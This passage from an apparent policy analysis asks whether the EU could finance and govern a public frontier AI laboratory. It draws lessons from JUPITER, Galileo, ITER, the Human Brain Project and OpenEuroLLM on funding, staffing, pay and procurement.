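The difficulty is that the rest of the world is building too. Common estimates put Europe's present share of AI computing at about 5%. If world capacity grew fourfold by 2030, Europe would need twelve times as much as it has now:

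(15% ÷ 5%) × 4 = 12

ABC News reports that the seven gigafactories would more than double the capacity of the Union's public AI centres. That is far short of twelvefold growth, so private companies would have to build most of the rest. Some of them would be American, and a data centre that Microsoft built in Spain might count towards the 15% without providing chips to any European laboratory. The target is therefore a poor guide to whether the Union could supply its own project.

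### Whether Europe lacks money or a way to commit it

The EU budget supports the view that money is the binding limit. The laboratory would use up most of the current research programme's budget, and the next EU budget has no obvious source of funding for it. National budgets are also strained. In 2024 the Council opened excessive deficit procedures against several countries, including France, Italy and Poland, which are all founders of EFAI.

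The opposing argument is that Europe is rich but fails to direct its savings into projects like this one. Draghi's report on competitiveness found that EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States. The laboratory's yearly cost is less than 1% of those EU savings. If the member states split the cost in proportion to national income, Germany would pay roughly a quarter, or about €2.6 billion a year, which is a large sum but one it could clearly afford.

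The size of Europe's savings, however, is little evidence that a public laboratory could be funded. Households keep much of their money in banks and pension funds, which look for safety or a return. These might invest in a data centre with reliable customers or in shares of a promising company, but a non-profit laboratory pays no dividends and has no shares to sell. Governments would have to tax or borrow the savings to fund it, and the budget rules would then apply again. The argument about idle savings therefore supports STEF and the gigafactories more than it supports a laboratory.

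*Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) argues that EU plans reach their targets when the Union buys something itself or guarantees a market, and miss them when they rely on private money. The gigafactories combine the two approaches, since the Union promises to buy computing time but expects investors to supply two-thirds of the money. STEF would depend more on private partners.

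EFAI is a useful test of the claim that Europe lacks only a mechanism for raising the money. Its seven founders did not need the consent of 27 governments, a new own resource or a vote in the European Parliament. They announced a little over €1 billion, most of it pledged by companies. The unanimity rules cannot explain why they did not raise more. A preference for spending at home probably explains more, as the much larger subsidy programme of 19 member states suggests.

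## Whether EU bodies can direct a large technical project

A laboratory with enough money could still fail if the body in charge hired too slowly, could not settle disputes or kept paying for a plan that no longer made sense. Five projects show how EU bodies have handled these problems. JUPITER is a supercomputer in western Germany, Galileo is Europe's satellite navigation system, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the Union and six other partners are building in southern France. The Human Brain Project was meant to simulate the brain on computers, and OpenEuroLLM is training language models for all the Union's official languages.

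| Project | Legal form | Who directed it | Early plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER | Joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | EuroHPC bought it, the Jülich research centre runs it | €500 million; installation from 2023 | €500 million; opened in September 2025 |
| Galileo | Joint undertaking until 2006, then an EU programme | The joint undertaking, later the Commission with the European Space Agency | About €3.2 billion; service from 2008 | More than €10 billion budgeted up to 2020; first services in December 2016 |
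| ITER (EU share) | Joint undertaking under the Euratom treaty | An international organisation, to which Fusion for Energy supplies Europe's parts | €2.7 billion for construction; first operation in 2016 | €25.8 billion expected in all; research to start in 2035 |
| Human Brain Project | Grant to a consortium | A Swiss university, later a broader leadership | About €1.2 billion over ten years | About €600 million; ended in 2023 without the simulation |
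| OpenEuroLLM | Grant to a consortium | Charles University in Prague | €37.4 million; three years from February 2025 | Small test models by March 2026 |

The table exaggerates the cost increases for Galileo and ITER. Galileo's later budgets also cover running the service and a smaller companion system, and the two ITER figures differ in scope and use prices from different years. The delays are easier to compare.

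### JUPITER

The JUPITER supercomputer is the best recent evidence that the Union can direct a large technical project. Slides published by RIKEN (2025), a Japanese research institute, give June 2022 as the date for the choice of host, October 2023 for the contract and November 2025 for the first run at one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) describes it as Europe's first supercomputer of this class. The Union paid half of the €500 million cost and the German federal research ministry a quarter, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). The project ran roughly a year behind the first plan, a modest delay for such a machine.

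EuroHPC did not need to know how to build or run the Jülich supercomputer. The Jülich centre had run supercomputers for decades. The Brussels Times' *EU launches supercomputer to boost AI development* reported that the French company Atos developed the machine, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Thomas Lippert, the centre's director, called it Europe's first internationally competitive machine for training AI models.

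The part of JUPITER that depended on a new European chip went less well. This second section is to have 1,300 units, each with two Rhea1 processors from the French company SiPearl. At the inauguration, ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance* reported that the section had been postponed to 2026 because the chip was significantly delayed. EuroHPC is evidently better at buying finished technology than at developing new technology, which a frontier laboratory would have to do.

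EuroHPC can change its priorities quickly. In September 2024, three months after the Council allowed it to support AI factories, it opened the first calls for them, and by December it had chosen seven hosts. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found, in its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year*, that this rapid change led EuroHPC to cancel or postpone several other investments and to pay out only 19% of its 2024 budget for investments under the Digital Europe Programme.

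Getting the machines took much longer. Finland's LUMI centre was among the seven hosts, but EuroHPC published its choice of supplier for the new LUMI-AI supercomputer only on 31 August 2026, some 20 months later, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year.

### Galileo

Galileo began as a joint undertaking, the legal form that supporters of an AI laboratory now recommend. In 2002 the Council founded the Galileo Joint Undertaking under the forerunner of Article 187, with the Union and the European Space Agency (ESA) as its first members. It was to oversee development and find a private company to deploy the satellites and run the service. The company would pay at least two-thirds of the €2.1 billion deployment cost and earn the money back from users.

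Two groups of companies bid to run Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, then merged their offers in 2005, which left the joint undertaking with no other bidder to negotiate with. The companies did not want to bear the risk that the satellites would fail, or that few people would pay for a signal when the American GPS was free. Meanwhile, governments quarrelled over the headquarters and control centres until a mediator divided them among several countries. In 2007 ministers gave up on the private contract and agreed to pay for the whole system from the EU budget.

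In 2009 the European Court of Auditors examined why the public-private partnership for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation programme, had failed. The cost of the development phase had almost doubled, from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion, and the programme was five years late. The auditors found that the Commission had prepared the partnership badly and had not led the programme adequately. Member states had delayed decisions in order to help their own industries. The joint undertaking was supposed to supervise the technical work but had neither a complete budget nor enough authority to do it.

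After the takeover, the Union owned the system, the Commission managed the programme and ESA ordered the satellites. Galileo still had setbacks, including a launch that left two satellites in the wrong orbits in 2014 and a service failure that lasted about six days in July 2019. But the system works. Billions of phones can use it, and its free signal is accurate to about a metre.

The gigafactories depend on private investors for two-thirds of their funding, the same share that Galileo's planners expected. They are more likely to get it, because companies already pay for AI computing, whereas Galileo had to compete with GPS, which is free. A public laboratory that published its models would be closer to Galileo's position, and its founders should assume that public money will have to cover nearly all the costs.

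Galileo is a less encouraging precedent for the technical work. ESA already knew how to order and test satellites, so the Commission could turn to it when the joint undertaking failed. No European public body has comparable experience with frontier models. Galileo was also still useful eight years late, while a model that would have been at the frontier in 2026 will probably interest few people in 2034.

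### ITER and Fusion for Energy

The Union has much less control over ITER. An international organisation in France directs the project for seven members: the Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The Union covers about 45% of the construction costs. Fusion for Energy, a joint undertaking founded in 2007 under the Euratom treaty, orders Europe's share of the parts and buildings and pays Europe's cash contribution.

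ITER's members deliver most of their contributions as finished components, and they divided the work partly so that each country's industry could learn from it. For example, Europe is making five of the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea four. In 2022 the ITER organisation disclosed that the first sectors did not fit together accurately enough and that cooling pipes had cracked, and repairs took years. No single manager could have moved all the work to the best supplier, because the members had settled who would make what by international agreement.

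In June 2024 the organisation proposed a new plan that moved the start of research operations to 2035 and the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. According to the European Court of Auditors, the new plan was the main reason Fusion for Energy raised its estimate of the cost of what it must deliver from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion within a year. The members have let the organisation work to this plan but have not formally approved it.

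The auditors think Fusion for Energy has not properly recorded the risks of the new plan. The ITER agreement expires in 2042 unless the members extend it, and the French decree on the reactor requires it to be operating before April 2037. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that such risks could jeopardise the EU's contribution. In *Discharge 2024*, its yearly review of the accounts, the European Parliament also criticised widespread personal conflicts, harassment and too much reliance on outside contractors.

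Like frontier AI, ITER is something nobody has built before. It is otherwise an unfairly hard case, because an AI laboratory would not need a nuclear licence or Russia's agreement. ITER's system of contributions in kind is a more relevant warning. EFAI's founders are also contributing in kind, by giving computing time instead of cash, and the laboratory might have to fit together parts that others chose.

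### The Human Brain Project

Of the five, the Human Brain Project is probably the most like a frontier laboratory, since it combined basic science, very large-scale computing and a bold promise. In 2013 the Commission selected it as one of two research "flagships", each due to receive up to €1 billion over ten years from the Union and other funders. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne coordinated the project, which was a consortium working under EU grants. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years.

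Many neuroscientists thought far too little was known about the brain to simulate it. The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group studying thinking and behaviour from the core plan. Several hundred scientists signed an open letter to the Commission calling for an independent review and threatening a boycott.

In 2015 a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre, reported that Markram belonged to both the bodies that managed the project and the boards that were supposed to advise it, so he was partly supervising himself. The committee recommended sharing leadership and bringing back the excluded research. The consortium replaced its three-member executive committee that year and then concentrated on building research tools.

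The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. It produced a detailed digital atlas of the brain and a set of shared computing services called EBRAINS, but it did not come close to simulating a human brain.

In this case, the Commission gave one scientist a great deal of money and freedom to pursue his vision, and the trouble began because nobody inside the project could check him. That doesn't fit the usual complaint that Brussels interferes too much. The Centre for Future Generations' design would give programme directors similar freedom. Its independent advisers are a sensible precaution, but the founders would need to make sure that no director could choose the advisers.

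The revolt also happened because the field disagreed about whether the goal was reachable, and better rules would not have settled that disagreement. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether larger models or new methods will matter most, so a laboratory committed to one answer for ten years could face a similar revolt.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is the only one of the five that trains language models. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists Charles University as coordinator and universities, companies and computing centres from several countries as participants. The Digital Europe Programme provides €20.6 million of the project's €37.4 million budget. About 20 organisations share that budget, which is about a tenth of one percent of what Juijn and colleagues thought their laboratory would need over the same period.

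The money did not cover enough computing time, which the consortium had to secure separately. In December 2025, ten months after the project started, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers, including JUPITER. That is about a third of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The four machines are in different countries and have different chips, so the consortium cannot simply use them as one large computer.

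By March 2026 the consortium had trained models with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It planned a model with 8 billion parameters by the next summer and a larger one after that, and said it would need more computing time (OpenEuroLLM 2026). The small models are experiments to guide the design of the larger ones, which is good practice. But even the planned 8-billion-parameter model would be about one-fiftieth the size of Meta's, which had 405 billion.

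Other public projects in Europe have got further. EuroLLM, a separate project with a similar name, has released a 22-billion-parameter model that covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. It also received 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for its next models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Public institutions can therefore train medium-sized models, and the Swiss did so with one supercomputer and a few partners.

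OpenEuroLLM aims for openness and good coverage of European languages, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at frontier AI. But it is evidence of what the Union's normal method produces when applied to AI. Calls for proposals favour wide consortia, whose members divide the budget and apply separately for computing time.

### Hiring and pay

In 2021 the Commission gave EuroHPC 39 new posts, which would bring its staff to 54, and expected it to fill them all by the end of 2023. According to the European Court of Auditors, EuroHPC had 36 employees then and 40 a year later, when 14 of the new posts were still vacant. Those 40 people were responsible for a programme of about €7 billion, or about €175 million per employee.

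EuroHPC ended 2024 with €905 million in unspent cash, so a shortage of staff is a more likely reason for some of its delays than a shortage of money. The auditors say only that the vacancies may prevent it from carrying out its plans. The European Parliament's *2022 discharge* had already noted that hiring many people quickly created a risk of breaking the recruitment rules. EuroHPC was therefore under pressure to hire faster while following a careful procedure for every appointment.

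The EU Staff Regulations and related conditions for temporary and contract staff fix pay by grade and length of service. In 2025 the basic monthly salary for administrators ranged from about €6,000 for a new graduate to about €25,000 for the most senior officials. Staff pay an EU income tax instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually receive an extra 16%. The rules do not adjust salaries for the high rents in Luxembourg, where EuroHPC is based.

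Frontier AI companies pay far more than EU institutions. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research posts with salaries of roughly $300,000 to $600,000 a year, and company shares could be worth much more. Meta reportedly offered a few leading researchers packages of over $100 million. Even the average of €500,000 per employee in Juijn and colleagues' budget is well above the basic salary of the Commission's highest officials, about €300,000 a year.

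A joint undertaking could in principle have different staff rules, because the Staff Regulations apply to an EU body only if its founding act provides for it. The European Central Bank and the European Investment Bank have their own pay systems, but both have a special status in the treaties. Under Article 336 TFEU, the Parliament and the Council together set the employment conditions of EU staff, so a Council regulation that created a new pay scale for a laboratory without the Parliament's agreement might not survive a legal challenge.

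Another risk is that staff will sue over unequal pay, as they did at the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment in England. JET was a Euratom joint undertaking, but many of its staff worked for the British atomic energy authority on lower British pay. In 1996 an EU court found that the difference in treatment was no longer justified (T-177/94). A laboratory that hired famous researchers on special contracts and everyone else on EU scales should expect similar claims.

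The simplest solution is probably for a university or a national non-profit to employ the researchers. JUPITER already works in a similar way, since Jülich employs the people who run it. The joint undertaking would pay the university or non-profit through a contract or grant, but it would have less control over the research team.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is a useful test of whom EU pay can attract. The Commission planned for about 140 staff and had more than 125 by 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. It hired many of the specialists as contract staff, whose jobs normally end after six years and whose pay starts at a little over €4,000 a month. It is encouraging that the office could fill most of its posts, but supervising models requires fewer people with rare skills than training them does.

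A public body can hire some excellent researchers without matching company pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted researchers from leading laboratories with salaries of up to about £145,000, which is roughly what an EU official in a senior grade earns. The EU could therefore compete with the institute under its present pay scales if it gave outstanding researchers the grades that it now mostly gives to managers. Meta could still outbid it, but the offer would be much better than a contract at €4,000 a month.

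### Buying equipment and changing plans

The Union's Financial Regulation normally requires a public body to describe what it wants, invite competing bids and judge them by criteria announced in advance. This protects taxpayers from favouritism, but it also means that a buyer whose requirements change substantially must usually start a new tender. In November 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking published two board decisions on the same day, one cancelling the tender for an industrial supercomputer and the other launching a new one.

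Changing a signed contract is difficult too. A buyer may order additional goods from the same supplier if switching would be impractical, but normally only up to half the value of the original contract. An AI laboratory that needed three times as many chips halfway through a project would face this limit. The auditors found one financial error in the 30 Fusion for Energy payments they checked for 2024. Fusion for Energy had substantially changed two building contracts without a new procurement procedure.

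Procurement rules have exemptions for emergencies that the buyer could not have foreseen, products that only one company can supply, and goods made purely for research. None fits ordinary AI chips very well, because manufacturers mass-produce them and several companies sell the servers. A framework contract would help more, because the laboratory could order equipment under it as needed, usually for up to four years. A joint undertaking can write its own financial rules, but needs the Commission's consent to depart from the standard ones.

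The gigafactory programme needed a special arrangement to satisfy the Financial Regulation. Agence Europe's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, Horizon Europe 2028-2034 programme and ScaleUp Europe Fund* explains that EuroHPC and the states buy computing time under a joint agreement, which ten governments had not seen in draft when they voted.

A laboratory set up under national law could still be subject to EU procurement law, which also covers non-profit bodies that serve the public interest if the state provides most of their money, supervises their management or appoints most of their board. Companies have pledged most of EFAI's money, so it might fall outside these rules, which would be a practical advantage over a joint undertaking.

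By mid-November 2026, EuroHPC's board had amended that year's work programme nine times. A director working under an annual plan can therefore still change course during the year, although each amendment takes time to prepare and requires the governments' approval.

### What the auditors check

EU auditors mostly check whether a body has kept reliable accounts and spent its money lawfully. For 2024, they gave all 12 joint undertakings and similar bodies clean opinions on both, including Fusion for Energy, whose expected costs for ITER rose by more than €4 billion that year. A clean opinion is good evidence that nobody has misused the money, but it hardly shows that a project is going well.

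Many of the errors the auditors find concern staff costs. Researchers with an EU grant may claim the wrong hourly rate or keep poor records of their time. EuroHPC was so busy with its AI factories in 2024 that it fell behind in checking cost reports, and it spent only 27% of that year's budget for payments on older research grants. The Union can avoid much of this by paying a fixed sum for finished work, as it increasingly does under Horizon Europe. That method suits research with a clear end product better than open-ended experiments.

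Other findings concern how governments designed a programme. Under EuroHPC's present rules, private members were supposed to contribute €900 million, but they had contributed €2.8 million by the end of 2024. They can contribute only through certain research grants, which are a very small part of EuroHPC's work. The auditors first reported this problem in 2021. That restriction is in EuroHPC's founding regulation, so its managers could not change it.

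The Court of Auditors' 2024 special report on AI found a similar weakness at a higher level. The Commission had increased research spending as planned, but it had no good system for checking whether the results reached the market and no effective ways to coordinate its investments with those of the member states. Several shared facilities for testing AI also started late. The report recommended better tracking of AI spending. It predates the AI factories and gigafactories, so it offers little evidence about the Union's present computing programme.

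In 2025 the auditors found the same division of control in the European Chips Act. The Commission was responsible for only about 5% of the expected €86 billion, while governments and companies decided how to spend most of the rest. The Union's target of 20% of the world chip market by 2030 therefore depended mainly on their decisions, and the auditors thought the Union was very unlikely to reach it.

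### Why some projects did better

Nearly every case involved delays. Galileo's first services came eight years late, ITER will start research 19 years after the original date for first operation, and EuroHPC missed its hiring deadline by more than a year. But Galileo and JUPITER are in daily use, and the Union paid to finish Galileo when private investors would not.

Large technical projects run late elsewhere too. The US military ordered a new ground control system for GPS in 2010, expected it by 2016 and accepted it only in 2025. So delay alone does not show that EU bodies are unusually bad at managing them.

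JET is a better comparison because it was in the same field as ITER. Governments argued for about two years over the site before choosing Culham, near Oxford, in 1977. The joint undertaking then built the machine roughly on schedule and within budget, and it began operating in 1983. In 1997 JET set a world record for fusion power. A European joint undertaking has therefore directed a leading research team, though none has done so in AI.

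JET had one site, one management and a common budget, about 80% of which came from Euratom. Unlike ITER's members, JET's did not each insist on building a separate part of the machine. ITER is also much larger and harder to build, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of management. But other, more successful projects have similar features. Galileo recovered when the Union became its only owner, and JUPITER has one operator on one site.

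The successful projects also had people who already knew the work. ESA had ordered satellites before, Jülich had run supercomputers, and national fusion laboratories sent experienced staff to JET. Galileo and JUPITER also benefited from a purpose that hardly changed while others built them. The Human Brain Project, which had neither a settled goal nor an independent check on its leader, failed despite having a single management.

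The Union could use an AI laboratory's founding regulation to give it a single site, a common budget and independent advisers, but it could not provide experienced staff that way. JET borrowed its physicists from public laboratories when almost nobody else wanted to hire them, whereas the people who know how to train a frontier model mostly work for companies that will pay a great deal to keep them.
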